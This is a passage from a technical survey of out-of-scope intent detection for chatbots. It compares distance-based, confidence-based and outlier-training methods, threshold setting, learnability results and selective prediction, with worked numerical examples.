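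*NNK-Means*, which Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, apply to text, replaces the stored training set with a smaller set of cluster centres. Ordinary clustering assigns each training vector to one centre. NNK-Means is a soft clustering method, so it describes each vector as a weighted mix of several nearby centres, with no negative weights. Training alternates between finding the weights that best rebuild each vector and moving the centres to reduce the remaining error. For a new request, up to a constant, the score is the error of the best possible mix:

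d(x) = min over θ ≥ 0 of ½ ‖φ(x) − Σⱼ θⱼ φ(cⱼ)‖²

Here the cⱼ are the centres nearest to the request's vector, the θⱼ are their weights, and φ is the representation in which the method measures similarity. If the centres were (1, 0) and (0, 1) and φ left vectors unchanged, a request at (0.5, 0.5) would have an error of zero. A request at (−0.5, 0.5) would have an error of 0.125, because no mix with non-negative weights can produce the −0.5.

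If the two centres belong to different intents, a request halfway between them can be easy to rebuild and still belong to neither. A class-wise version prevents this by using only one intent's centres at a time, but on the CLINC150 test set it took 85.7 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the ordinary version, and its AUROC was no better.

Gulati and colleagues give examples in which the error is misleading. They trained on some of the topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, including the for-sale group. An advertisement for medical amplifier boards, from an unsupported medical group, had an error of 0.20, while a jokey offer to take unwanted beekeeping equipment, from the supported for-sale group, had an error of 0.44. Any threshold low enough to reject the first post would also reject the second. However, the amplifier post is an advertisement, so its label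 reflects where someone posted it more than what it is.

### Disagreement between repeated runs

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network on each pass. Operators normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, the same request gives slightly different probabilities every time, and the variation can serve as a detection score. With T passes, where pₜ is the probability that pass t gives to the label with the highest average, and p̄ is that average:

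v(x) = (1/T) × Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²

If five passes with different parts of the network active give a label scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.04. If all five give 0.94, the variance is zero. In the second case, the label does not depend on which parts of the network are active, but it can still be wrong, because an unsupported request that shares its main features with a supported intent can get that intent's label on every pass.

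Each request also needs T passes instead of one. Zaera and colleagues cite the repeated dropout runs as one reason Arora, Jain and Merugu's 2024 system is harder to scale, and they chose NNK-Means for their own system.

### Why distances often beat output probabilities

Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on supported intents and computed both MSP and the Mahalanobis distance from the same model, so any difference in results comes from the score. On CLINC150, AUROC was 0.971 for MSP and 0.984 for the distance. Catching 95% of the out-of-scope queries meant refusing 11.6% of the supported ones with MSP and 6.8% with the distance. The distance also did better on ROSTD, where AUROC was above 0.99 for both, and on SNIPS, a set of seven voice-assistant intents, some of which they withheld.

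Much of this is due to the last layer, which reduces 768 numbers to 150 label scores. The vector can therefore move in at least 618 independent directions without changing any label score. A request can differ from every training request in one of those directions without affecting MSP or energy, but a distance computed on the full vector will change.

Podolskiy and colleagues found that out-of-scope requests differ from supported ones in directions along which supported requests vary little. After fine-tuning, the centres of the 150 intents were almost at right angles to one another, and supported requests lay very close to their own intent's centre, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Supported requests therefore varied mainly along about as many directions as there were intents. When the researchers split the Mahalanobis distance into one term per direction, ordered from the most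 to the least variable, only out-of-scope requests had large terms after the 150th. Mahalanobis distance magnifies these terms by dividing by the variance. Euclidean distance, which does not divide by the variance, did much worse.

The Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP depends on the encoder. With an older convolutional network on SNIPS, the distance had an AUROC of 0.871, lower than MSP's 0.937. Podolskiy and colleagues also tested distilled encoders, which are smaller models that imitate a larger one, and found that distillation weakened MSP's performance but hardly affected the distance's.

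Distance-based scoring can still miss out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which is out of scope. On SNIPS, results dropped sharply when only one of two related search intents was supported, because training on the remaining intents did not require the encoder to separate the two. Some of the worst errors on CLINC150 were labeling errors. For example, the dataset marks a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope even though weather is a supported intent.

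### When fine-tuning helps and when it harms

Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on the supported intents is crucial, while Uppaal and colleagues found that RoBERTa could be a nearly perfect detector without any fine-tuning. Both results hold because the two groups ran different kinds of tests.

Uppaal and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups as the supported data and took unfamiliar texts from other datasets, including RTE, a set of sentence pairs for a reasoning task. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the newsgroup posts, the best fine-tuned model accepted 24.8% of RTE, while the model without fine-tuning accepted none. Before fine-tuning, all the newsgroup posts formed one tight cluster, with the centres of their topics only about 1.5 degrees apart, and text from another source fell outside it. After fine-tuning for one pass through the training data, the centres were about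 91 degrees apart. This separation helps the model tell topics apart but leaves wide gaps between the clusters. Uppaal and colleagues report that unfamiliar texts end up in those gaps, near the topics they most resemble.

Longer fine-tuning made detection worse. For one fine-tuning method, AUROC on RTE fell from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten, so the paper recommends stopping early. Training only the last layer leaves the encoder's vectors unchanged, but the classifier reached only 61% accuracy on the newsgroup topics after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

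The result reversed when supported and unsupported texts came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues divided one collection of news items by category and treated some categories as unsupported. Without fine-tuning, the two groups overlapped heavily. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 0.816 to 0.925, and that of Mahalanobis distance from 0.550, barely better than chance, to 0.877. Fine-tuning helps here because it pulls each category together, which separates categories that the original encoder had mixed.

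A bank's assistant mostly receives short messages from customers, so it is much closer to the second case. Tests across datasets can also reward a detector for rejecting valid inputs in an unfamiliar style, as with the Yelp reviews earlier. One test treated short film-review sentences from SST-2 as unfamiliar to a model for longer IMDB film reviews. Both datasets have the same task and labels, positive or negative, so the SST-2 sentences are in scope. The untouched model's Mahalanobis distance separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.996, which counted as a success in the experiment.

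### How the scores rank

Gulati and colleagues give the broadest comparison on intent data. They computed all the scores from the same small fine-tuned sentence encoder and averaged the AUROC over five runs. The table shows three of their tests. Half of BANKING77's intents were unsupported in the first test, and a quarter of the newsgroup topics were unsupported in the last.

| Score | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | 20 Newsgroups |
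|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.883 | 0.964 | 0.818 |
| Energy | 0.890 | 0.971 | 0.839 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.926 | 0.978 | 0.759 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.823 |
| NNK-Means | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.822 |

On both intent datasets, scores based on the encoder's vectors beat those based on label outputs, by about three to four points on BANKING77 and one or two on CLINC150. The differences among the vector-based scores are too small to pick a winner, especially as Gulati and colleagues were proposing one of them, NNK-Means. Speed and memory use are better reasons to choose. On CLINC150, nearest-neighbour search took 7.0 seconds for the test set and needed all 15,000 training vectors. NNK-Means took 0.6 seconds with 2,000 centres, and the Mahalanobis distance was about as fast. The ranking was different on the newsgroup posts, where energy came first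 and the Mahalanobis distance last.

The ranking changes again when examples are scarce. With five examples per intent on SNIPS, Talur and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.893 for MSP, 0.889 for energy and only 0.766 for the uncorrected Mahalanobis distance. Shrinkage raised the Mahalanobis result to 0.902. On CLINC150, where five examples for each of 150 intents give 750 vectors, all four methods scored between 0.94 and 0.95. The uncorrected distance is therefore a poor choice for a new chatbot with few intents and few examples, and a team may lose little by using energy.

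Two comparisons from 2026 outside intent detection are relevant to how well the ranking generalises. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on text embeddings as detectors of toxic content. Nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.84 on the toxicity tests, well above energy, but its false positive rates at 95% recall were typically over 80%, too high for use. In five of six other results from the same comparison, it scored below energy, once as low as 0.22. Toxic and harmless messages can share a subject and vocabulary, so telling them apart is an extreme version of the near case. For image classifiers, *CORE* found that scores based on label outputs gave the most consistent results across network designs, while distance scores depended more on the design.

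### Setting a threshold from supported requests alone

Teams building a new chatbot have no record of the unsupported requests it will receive, but they can set the threshold using examples of supported ones. They keep some supported requests out of training, compute the detection score for each and choose a threshold that accepts a fixed share, by convention 95%. With 1,000 held-out requests, that threshold would refuse the 50 least familiar. The requests must be held out because the classifier tends to be more confident about its training examples, and because a training request's nearest neighbour in the stored set is itself.

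Rashwan and colleagues describe this rule for the top softmax probability, along with an alternative. For the first, they write that to accept a share 1 − α of supported requests, the threshold is set at the (1 − α)-quantile of the confidences. But the system accepts confidences above the threshold, so this would accept only the top α. The threshold should be the α-quantile. For 95% acceptance, that is the value that 5% of the confidences fall below.

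Their alternative is to try thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02 and keep the one with the highest accuracy on supported validation requests. If a refusal counts as an error, raising the threshold can never increase that accuracy, because it only turns answers into refusals, so no threshold can do better than zero. If refusals are left out of the calculation, the search tends to select very high thresholds, which keep only the easiest requests. A fixed acceptance rate at least makes the refusal rate explicit.

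That rate doesn't measure how many unsupported requests the system will catch. At thresholds that accepted 95% of supported requests, Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 92.7% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries with the Mahalanobis distance and 87.5% with MSP. At the same acceptance rate, Uppaal and colleagues' fine-tuned model caught only 53.5% of the news items from unsupported categories. A team needs some unsupported requests to measure its system's recall, even if it uses none to set the threshold.

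The 5% is approximate. A small chatbot may have only 100 supported requests to set aside, and if a threshold refuses five of them, the true false-refusal rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The refusals may also be uneven across intents. If there are 20 equally common intents, the chatbot could refuse every request for one of them and still have an overall rate of 5%.

Copying a threshold from another system is riskier still. In Sali and Toraman's tests, a single confidence threshold caught about twice the share of unsupported requests on some datasets as on others. Zaera and colleagues decide which requests go to a larger model using reconstruction error thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. These are not probabilities, and they mean little for a different encoder or set of centres.

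### What goes wrong when traffic changes

A threshold set on last month's requests keeps its false-refusal rate only while supported requests stay similar. A shift in how common each intent is is enough to change the rate. Suppose 80% of supported requests are balance inquiries and 20% are charge disputes. If the system refuses 2% of the inquiries and 17% of the disputes, its overall false-refusal rate is 5%. If a billing error then raises disputes to 60% of supported requests, the rate climbs to 11%, even though the classifier, the threshold and the wording of each kind of request haven't changed.

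A change of wording can make a detector refuse far more valid requests. In the film-review test, Uppaal and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of IMDB reviews, so 5% were refused. An operator would also consider the SST-2 sentences valid, but with the Mahalanobis distance, the fine-tuned model refused 38.2% of them and the model without fine-tuning refused 99.6%. A bank could see a milder version of this effect if it moved its assistant from a website to a messaging app, where customers write more briefly.

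The team also has to reset a distance threshold whenever it adds intents and retrains the classifier. Talur and colleagues trained classifiers on growing subsets of CLINC150 and measured how far out-of-scope queries were from the nearest intent centre. Going from 3 intents to 20 cut the minimum distance by 20%, and with all 150 the average distance between supported and unsupported requests was 37% smaller. Because these distances shrink as intents are added, a threshold chosen for a short list lets more unsupported requests through on a longer one.

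An operator sees only the total share of requests refused, which is πR + (1 − π)F, where π is the out-of-scope share, R is the recall and F is the false-refusal rate. If that total rises from 10% to 15%, customers may be asking for more things the assistant doesn't support, or they may be asking for supported things in new words. Only the second calls for a change to the threshold, and the operator can tell them apart only by labelling a sample of the refused requests. The accepted requests need sampling too, because a fall in recall lowers the refusal rate and can look like an improvement.

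## Training a classifier to recognise what it does not cover

No threshold can separate a supported request from an unsupported one if the classifier gives both nearly the same vector. Teams that can retrain the classifier can instead add a label for unsupported requests, or train it to learn how large a region each supported intent occupies in the vector space.

### An extra class for real unsupported requests

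The most direct method is to add the extra label described earlier. The team trains a classifier with K + 1 labels, using real unsupported requests as examples of the last one. The system refuses a request whenever the classifier chooses that label, so the method needs no threshold.

How readily the classifier refuses requests depends on the mix of its training data, because the usual loss pushes its probabilities towards the label frequencies in that data. In the 2019 tests on CLINC150, the smaller training set had 100 out-of-scope queries and 15,000 supported ones, or odds of 1 to 150. If one live request in five is unsupported, the real odds are 1 to 4, which is 37.5 times higher. A team can correct for this by multiplying the odds of the "none of these" label by 37.5. If the classifier gives that label a probability of 5%, the corrected odds are 0.0526 × 37.5 = 1.97, a probability of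 66%, and the system refuses the request. But the correction assumes that live unsupported requests resemble the training examples, and they often don't.

Labelling real examples is also time-consuming and labour-intensive, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*. They warn that a single class may fail when it has to hold requests with unrelated meanings. A bank's extra class, for example, might contain a football question, a recipe and a mortgage enquiry. The mortgage enquiry has more in common with the supported loan intents than with the recipe, so the classifier has to separate it from similar requests and group it with dissimilar ones.

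### Mixing supported requests to make outliers

A team without real examples can make substitutes. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, train the extra class on two kinds of artificial outlier. "Easy" ones are sentences from public datasets, such as SQuAD 2.0 questions and Yelp and IMDB reviews. "Hard" ones are not sentences at all. The method takes the encoder's vectors h_α and h_β for two supported requests with different intents and mixes them:

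h_oos = θ h_β + (1 − θ) h_α, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Suppose a balance request has the vector (1, 0) and a transfer request has (0, 1). Mixing them with θ = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two. Training the classifier to label that point "none of these" shrinks the region it assigns to each supported intent. With θ = 0.05, the mixture is (0.95, 0.05), which is almost identical to a real balance request but is labelled as unsupported. Such points make the boundary more precise, but too many of them cause the classifier to reject valid requests.

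Each training batch contains supported requests, open-domain sentences and mixtures in a ratio of about 1:1:4. The encoder and the classifier train together, so the outliers also change the encoder's vectors. Zhan and colleagues used CLINC150 to test how much each kind of outlier contributes, with 25% or 75% of the intents supported and the rest out of scope. The last row is included for comparison and is calculated from the approximate size of the test sets.

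| Outliers used in training | Accuracy, 25% supported | OOS F1, 25% supported | Accuracy, 75% supported | OOS F1, 75% supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | – | 57.4% | – |
| Open-domain sentences | 37.6% | 36.9% | 69.6% | 48.3% |
| Mixtures | 82.0% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Both | 88.4% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| *Refusing every request* | *80%* | *89%* | *41%* | *58%* |

Training on mixtures helped far more than training on open-domain sentences, probably because film reviews are too unlike requests to help the classifier learn the boundaries of its intents. The results with 25% of intents supported are less impressive than they look, because about four in five test requests were out of scope and a program that refused everything would nearly match the classifier trained on mixtures alone. With 75% supported, refusing everything scores badly, and the benefit of both kinds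 of outlier is clear.

The source of the open-domain sentences hardly mattered. When Zhan and colleagues replaced their half-million sentences with BANKING77 queries or with question titles from the programming site Stack Overflow, accuracy changed by about one point at most. BANKING77 gave slightly better accuracy than the other sources when 25% of CLINC150's intents were supported, but slightly worse when 75% were. CLINC150 also has banking intents, so when more of those were supported, the classifier was probably learning to refuse some requests that it should have accepted. A team that takes its outliers from its own subject area would face the same risk.

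On BANKING77, with 100 supported requests per batch, results were similar across a wide range of mixture counts but dropped significantly at 5,000. Zhan and colleagues suggest that with that many mixtures, some fall inside supported intents.

### Removing the words that carry the meaning

Arora and colleagues make outliers from text instead of vectors. Their method, negative augmentation, removes keywords from a supported training sentence or replaces them with random strings, then labels the result out of scope. "Cancel my mattress order" might become "my order" or "xqv my zzkp order". The altered sentence has the same pattern as the original, so the classifier can no longer recognise the intent from that pattern alone.

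Training on damaged sentences as out-of-scope examples addresses the fault described earlier, where a classifier stayed confident after researchers had blanked out most of the informative words. It doesn't directly teach the classifier to recognise fluent requests for a different service, such as "insure my mattress order". A damaged sentence can also still be a valid request, as when the method removes "today" from "cancel my order today".

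Arora and colleagues added these sentences to the training data of SetFit, a method that first fine-tunes a sentence encoder on pairs of sentences and then trains a classifier on its vectors. Average OOS recall rose from 0.378 to 0.489 across the three HINT3 chatbots and three in-house shopping datasets, but the average conceals large differences:

| Dataset | OOS recall without augmentation | OOS recall with augmentation |
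|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 0.563 | 0.681 |
| Curekart | 0.293 | 0.592 |
| Powerplay11 | 0.798 | 0.665 |
| ALC | 0.594 | 0.844 |
| ADP | 0.022 | 0.154 |
| OADP | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Recall fell on Powerplay11, but overall F1 rose from 0.612 to 0.639, so the classifier must have handled other requests better. Each recall figure comes from the setting with the best F1, and the false-refusal rate can differ between the two columns. The gain in recall therefore doesn't come purely from telling supported and unsupported requests apart better. Average F1, which is safer evidence, rose from 0.600 to 0.658. On OADP, the classifier caught no unsupported requests in either column. It was trained on questions to a shopping assistant and tested on questions from a Q&A forum, and training on damaged copies of the assistant's questions did not prepare it for the change.

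### Learning a boundary around each intent

Training on artificial outliers requires guessing what unsupported requests look like. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, avoid this by drawing a ball around each supported intent and refusing any request that falls outside all of them. Adaptive decision boundary (ADB) first fine-tunes BERT to classify the supported intents. It then takes the average vector of each intent as the centre c of its ball and learns the radius Δ from the supported requests. To keep the radius positive during training, ADB computes it from a free parameter Δ̂ as Δ = log(1 + exp(Δ̂)).

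A small radius refuses valid requests, and a large one lets unsupported requests in. The loss penalises both. For N training requests with vectors zᵢ, each compared with the centre and radius of its own intent, it is

L = (1/N) × Σᵢ [δᵢ (‖zᵢ − c‖ − Δ) + (1 − δᵢ)(Δ − ‖zᵢ − c‖)]

where δᵢ is 1 if the request lies outside its ball and 0 otherwise. Requests outside push the radius up, and requests inside push it down. At run time, the system refuses a request that lies outside every ball and otherwise gives it the label of the nearest centre.

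Both terms measure the gap between a request's distance and the radius, so the loss is the average of |‖zᵢ − c‖ − Δ|. This average is smallest when the radius Δ equals the median distance. Suppose five requests for one intent lie at distances 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 from the centre. A radius of 7 contains all five and gives a loss of 4.0, while a radius of 2 leaves out two and gives a loss of 1.4. Ignoring a few distant requests is useful when they are mislabelled. But in a larger set, the exact minimum would leave about half of an intent's training requests outside its ball, which is too many for practical use.

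In practice, the balls must have accepted more than half of the valid requests. A system that refused half of the requests for every supported intent could not have an F1 above 66.7% on those intents, and ADB scored between 70.9% and 88.6% in all its tests. Still, unlike a threshold set on held-out requests, the loss does not let an operator choose how many valid requests to refuse.

On BANKING77 with 25% of the intents supported, ADB's accuracy was 78.9%, against 64.2% for the best earlier method. Refusing every request would have scored 75.3%. With 75% of the intents supported, ADB's lead over the best earlier method shrank from 14.6 points to 2.6. One of the methods compared, maximum softmax probability, used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which makes it a weak baseline.

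DA-ADB, a follow-up by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, changes how the encoder learns before the balls are drawn. It measures how much closer each request is to its nearest centre than to the second nearest, and uses the difference to set the length of the request's vector. Training then concentrates on requests that lie between two intents. This helps separate supported intents from each other, but the encoder still learns nothing about unsupported ones.

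### Several clusters for one intent

People express the same intent in different ways, so a single ball fits the requests for an intent poorly. Suppose the requests for one intent form two groups on a line, one within 1 unit of position 0 and the other within 1 unit of position 10. A single ball centred at 5 needs a radius of 6 to contain both groups, so it also accepts everything in the empty gap between them. Two balls of radius 1, centred at 0 and 10, would cover both groups and exclude the gap.

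Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, divide each intent into two clusters. The vectors come from a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, which they leave untrained. The radius of a cluster is

r = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from its training requests to its centre. Distances are adjusted for the variance in each dimension. The system divides a new request's distance to each centre by that cluster's radius and refuses the request if every result is above 1. Two further stages, which use a language model with 135 million parameters, choose the intent of the requests that get through.

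The method had the highest OOS F1 in all nine combinations of three datasets and three shares of supported intents. Its overall accuracy was the highest only when 25% of the intents were supported. With 50% or 75%, DA-ADB was more accurate on every dataset. On BANKING77 with 75% supported, the new method had an OOS F1 of 86.5%, compared with 69.4% for DA-ADB, but its F1 on supported intents was 70.3%, compared with 85.9%.

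Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on supported intents to the stages that choose the intent, and suggest replacing them. The boundaries may also be responsible. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 on CLINC150, and if distances within a cluster were normally distributed, a radius of μ + 0.5σ would leave out about 31% of its requests. With λ = 1, their setting for the other datasets, it would leave out about 16%. Some of those requests may fall inside another ball, but the rest are false refusals that a better intent classifier couldn't correct, because they never reach it. Xu and colleagues also used some out-of-scope samples to choose λ, so the method still partly depends on having them.

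### DROID: two encoders, artificial outliers and a threshold

Rashwan and colleagues combine several of these ideas in DROID. It extends their earlier system DETER, which Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*. DROID works as follows:

1. Two encoders read each request. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) is a general-purpose model that produces 512 numbers. The other, TSDAE, produces 768 and learns from unlabelled text by recovering sentences from damaged copies.
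2. Both encoders stay frozen while two small networks reduce each output to 256 numbers. A third network reads the combined 512 numbers and assigns one of K + 1 labels.
3. For the extra label, each pass through the training data includes about 500 mixtures of supported requests, made with Zhan and colleagues' formula, and 500 questions from SQuAD 2.0.
4. The system refuses a request if its highest probability for a supported intent is below 0.7.

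The small networks have about 1.56 million trainable parameters, compared with roughly 125 million for Zhan and colleagues' method. Training them therefore takes little compute, but the two frozen encoders, which are not included in this count, still have to process every request.

The baselines were 12 earlier BERT-based methods from TEXTOIR, a platform for comparing open intent detectors. They included maximum softmax probability, local outlier factor, Zhan and colleagues' method, ADB and DA-ADB, but no LLM. DA-ADB had the best average of the 12 on every dataset. The table gives F1 for supported intents and for out-of-scope requests. The StackOverflow dataset consists of technical question titles in 20 classes.

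| Dataset | Intents supported | DROID, supported | DROID, OOS | DA-ADB, supported | DA-ADB, OOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 94.0% | 98.6% | 79.6% | 93.2% |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| BANKING77 | 25% | 85.0% | 96.6% | 73.1% | 86.6% |
| BANKING77 | 50% | 87.9% | 94.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 85.9% | 69.4% |
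| StackOverflow | 25% | 87.7% | 97.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
| StackOverflow | 50% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 74.6% |

DROID outscores the baselines in every comparison, but its largest leads on out-of-scope requests probably come from an easier test. Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to the test sets for BANKING77 and StackOverflow, but the baselines do not seem to have been tested on them. ADB's OOS F1 on BANKING77 with 75% of intents supported is 67.3% in DROID's comparison, within a point of the 66.5% it scored in its original test, which had no such queries.

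Adding 1,200 far out-of-scope queries to DA-ADB's BANKING77 test could cut DROID's lead from 22 points to 3. With 75% of the intents supported, about 760 test queries belong to the held-out intents. If DA-ADB's precision and recall were both 69.4%, it caught about 527 of them, missed 233 and wrongly refused 233 supported queries. If it also caught all 1,200 added queries, its F1 would rise to 1,727 / 1,960, or 88.1%. The CLINC150 comparison is fairer, because far out-of-scope queries are a normal part of that test.

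The training data raise a more serious doubt. Rashwan and colleagues say that the training outliers were mixtures and SQuAD questions, but their table of dataset sizes also lists the queries for held-out intents under training. Zawbaa and colleagues state that DETER used "unselected intents and synthetic outliers" as out-of-scope examples. If queries for the held-out intents served as training outliers, the classifier was trained on the same kinds of request that were counted as unknown in the test. The results would then show how well a classifier performs when trained on real out-of-scope examples, and would not be comparable with those of ADB, which was trained without any.

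Other details of the DROID evaluation also call for caution. Rashwan and colleagues describe the threshold as tuned only on supported requests, yet the validation set they used to choose it contained 221 open-domain questions. In DROID's results, the StackOverflow row for maximum softmax probability is a copy of the CLINC150 row. It lists an OOS F1 of 59.3% with 25% of the classes supported, while DETER's results list 11.7%. The copied row doesn't change which method ranked first. DETER scored slightly higher than DROID throughout the StackOverflow tests and on BANKING77's out-of-scope requests.

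Much of the benefit seems to come from the TSDAE encoder and the text it was trained on. Zawbaa and colleagues tested several versions on BANKING77 with 25% of the intents supported. When TSDAE was trained on unlabelled text from CLINC150, F1 was 87.5% on supported intents and 97.9% on out-of-scope requests. Training it on text from Ask Ubuntu, a technical forum, gave 62.4% and 88.5%. USE alone gave 52.7% and 90.0%, but refusing everything would also have scored about 90% on out-of-scope requests. CLINC150 includes banking intents, so its text is relevant to a bank's assistant, but the 1,200 queries added to the test set also came from CLINC150.

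The artificial outliers appear to matter less here than in Zhan and colleagues' tests. Rashwan and colleagues varied the number of outliers, starting at ten of each kind, and report that OOS F1 on CLINC150 and BANKING77 was typically 95% to 98% even with few. Adding more helped mainly on StackOverflow.

### What supported requests alone cannot teach

The examples for an extra class can't cover every kind of unsupported request. A mixture always lies on a straight line between two supported requests, so mixtures give the classifier little information about requests that lie beyond the supported intents rather than between them. Learned boundaries reject everything outside the balls, but which requests fall inside depends on an encoder that may not have been trained on any unsupported requests.

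Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when more supported data can solve the problem. Their "out-of-distribution" inputs are out of scope in the sense used here. The training sample S contains n labelled supported inputs and no others. Live inputs are a mixture of supported and unsupported ones in unknown proportions. The *risk* R of a classifier h is its average loss on that mixture D, counting both wrong labels and wrong decisions about scope. Detection is learnable if one training algorithm A satisfies

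average over S of [R(A(S)) − lowest R(h) among the available classifiers] ≤ ε(n)

for every mixture D under consideration, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The definition doesn't demand a perfect detector. It demands that the algorithm get as close as desired to the best available classifier, whatever the unsupported inputs turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always learn to recognise unsupported inputs from supported examples alone if every mixture of the two is possible, because they may overlap. Suppose that 10% of a bank's supported requests consist of the single word "card?", from customers who want to track a delivery, and that half of all live requests are unsupported. If none of the unsupported requests is "card?", the assistant should accept that message. If all of them are "card?", from people who want a type of card the bank doesn't offer, then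 unsupported "card?" messages make up 50% of traffic and supported ones only 5%, so the assistant should refuse. The training data are the same in both cases because they contain only supported requests, so collecting more of them can't reveal which case is real.

Fang and colleagues show that when supported and out-of-scope inputs do not overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn to separate them if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Intuitively, a large enough sample would then contain every supported input, and the classifier could refuse the rest. The set of texts of limited length is finite, but the guarantee is of little practical use because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word messages.

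Detection can be learnable when the possible distributions are restricted, for example to a finite number of supported ones that meet a further compatibility condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that it is learnable for images when the unsupported images differ clearly from the supported ones in both meaning and style, which is the far case. They do not expect any single algorithm to work everywhere. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) replace uniform learnability, which requires one guarantee to hold at the same sample size across all the cases considered, with non-uniform learnability, which lets the necessary sample size vary. This turns several of the negative results into positive ones, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. A team still can't tell from its supported requests alone how much data its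 own case needs.

Outliers help because they supply information that the theorem assumes is missing. In the "card?" example, even a few real unsupported messages would show which case applies to the bank. Artificial outliers are weaker evidence because they reflect a guess about unsupported requests, but the guess can be good enough to help. In Zhan and colleagues' ablation, mixtures and open-domain sentences together did better than either kind alone, whatever share of the intents was supported. Diversity matters more than volume, as DROID's gains levelled off at a few hundred outliers of each kind. Artificial outliers also take almost no effort to make, so a team with only a few dozen real unsupported requests may do better to train on artificial ones and keep the real ones for testing.

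## Deciding when to abstain

A detection score ranks requests by how unfamiliar they look, but the system also needs a threshold for declining them. That threshold depends on how likely an answer is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do. It matters little to the customer whether the assistant misread an unsupported request or picked the wrong label for a supported one. *Selective prediction*, the study of when a model should answer, counts both as errors.

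Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective predictor as a pair (f, g). The classifier f proposes an answer, and the rule g determines whether the system gives it or abstains. The rule is usually a threshold on a confidence score. Two numbers describe the result, *coverage* and *selective risk*:

coverage = requests answered / all requests

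selective risk = wrong answers / requests answered

Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests, 80 in scope and 20 out of scope (OOS). If it answers everything, it gets four in-scope requests and all 20 OOS requests wrong, an error rate of 24%. Now suppose it abstains on the 30 requests with the lowest confidence, which are 18 OOS requests and 12 in-scope ones, including three of the four it would have got wrong. It answers the other 70 and makes three errors, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 3/70, or about 4.3%. OOS recall is 90% (18 of 20) and the false-refusal rate is 15% (12 of 80). Customers lose only nine correct answers, because the assistant would have got the other three refused in-scope requests wrong.

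Other thresholds give other pairs of numbers:

| Requests refused | OOS requests among them | In-scope errors among them | Coverage | Wrong answers left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 24 | 24.0% |
| 15 | 12 | 1 | 85% | 11 | 12.9% |
| 30 | 18 | 3 | 70% | 3 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 20 | 4 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The area under it is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret this area as the expected error rate if coverage were picked at random. Joining the four points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.045.

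Even a perfect ranking would leave this area at 0.031. The system would refuse the 24 errors first, so the risk would stay at zero up to 76% coverage and then rise to 24% at full coverage. A random ranking would give an area of 0.24. When two systems use different classifiers, one may therefore have a smaller area just because its classifier is more accurate, even if its confidence is no better at identifying errors.

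### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, E the cost of an error and A the cost of abstaining, and let a correct answer cost nothing. Answering costs p × E on average, and abstaining costs A. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

p × E > A, or equivalently p > A / E

Under Chow's rule, which Franc and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, a system abstains when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once the system knows which side of the threshold a request falls on, a more exact probability would not change the decision.

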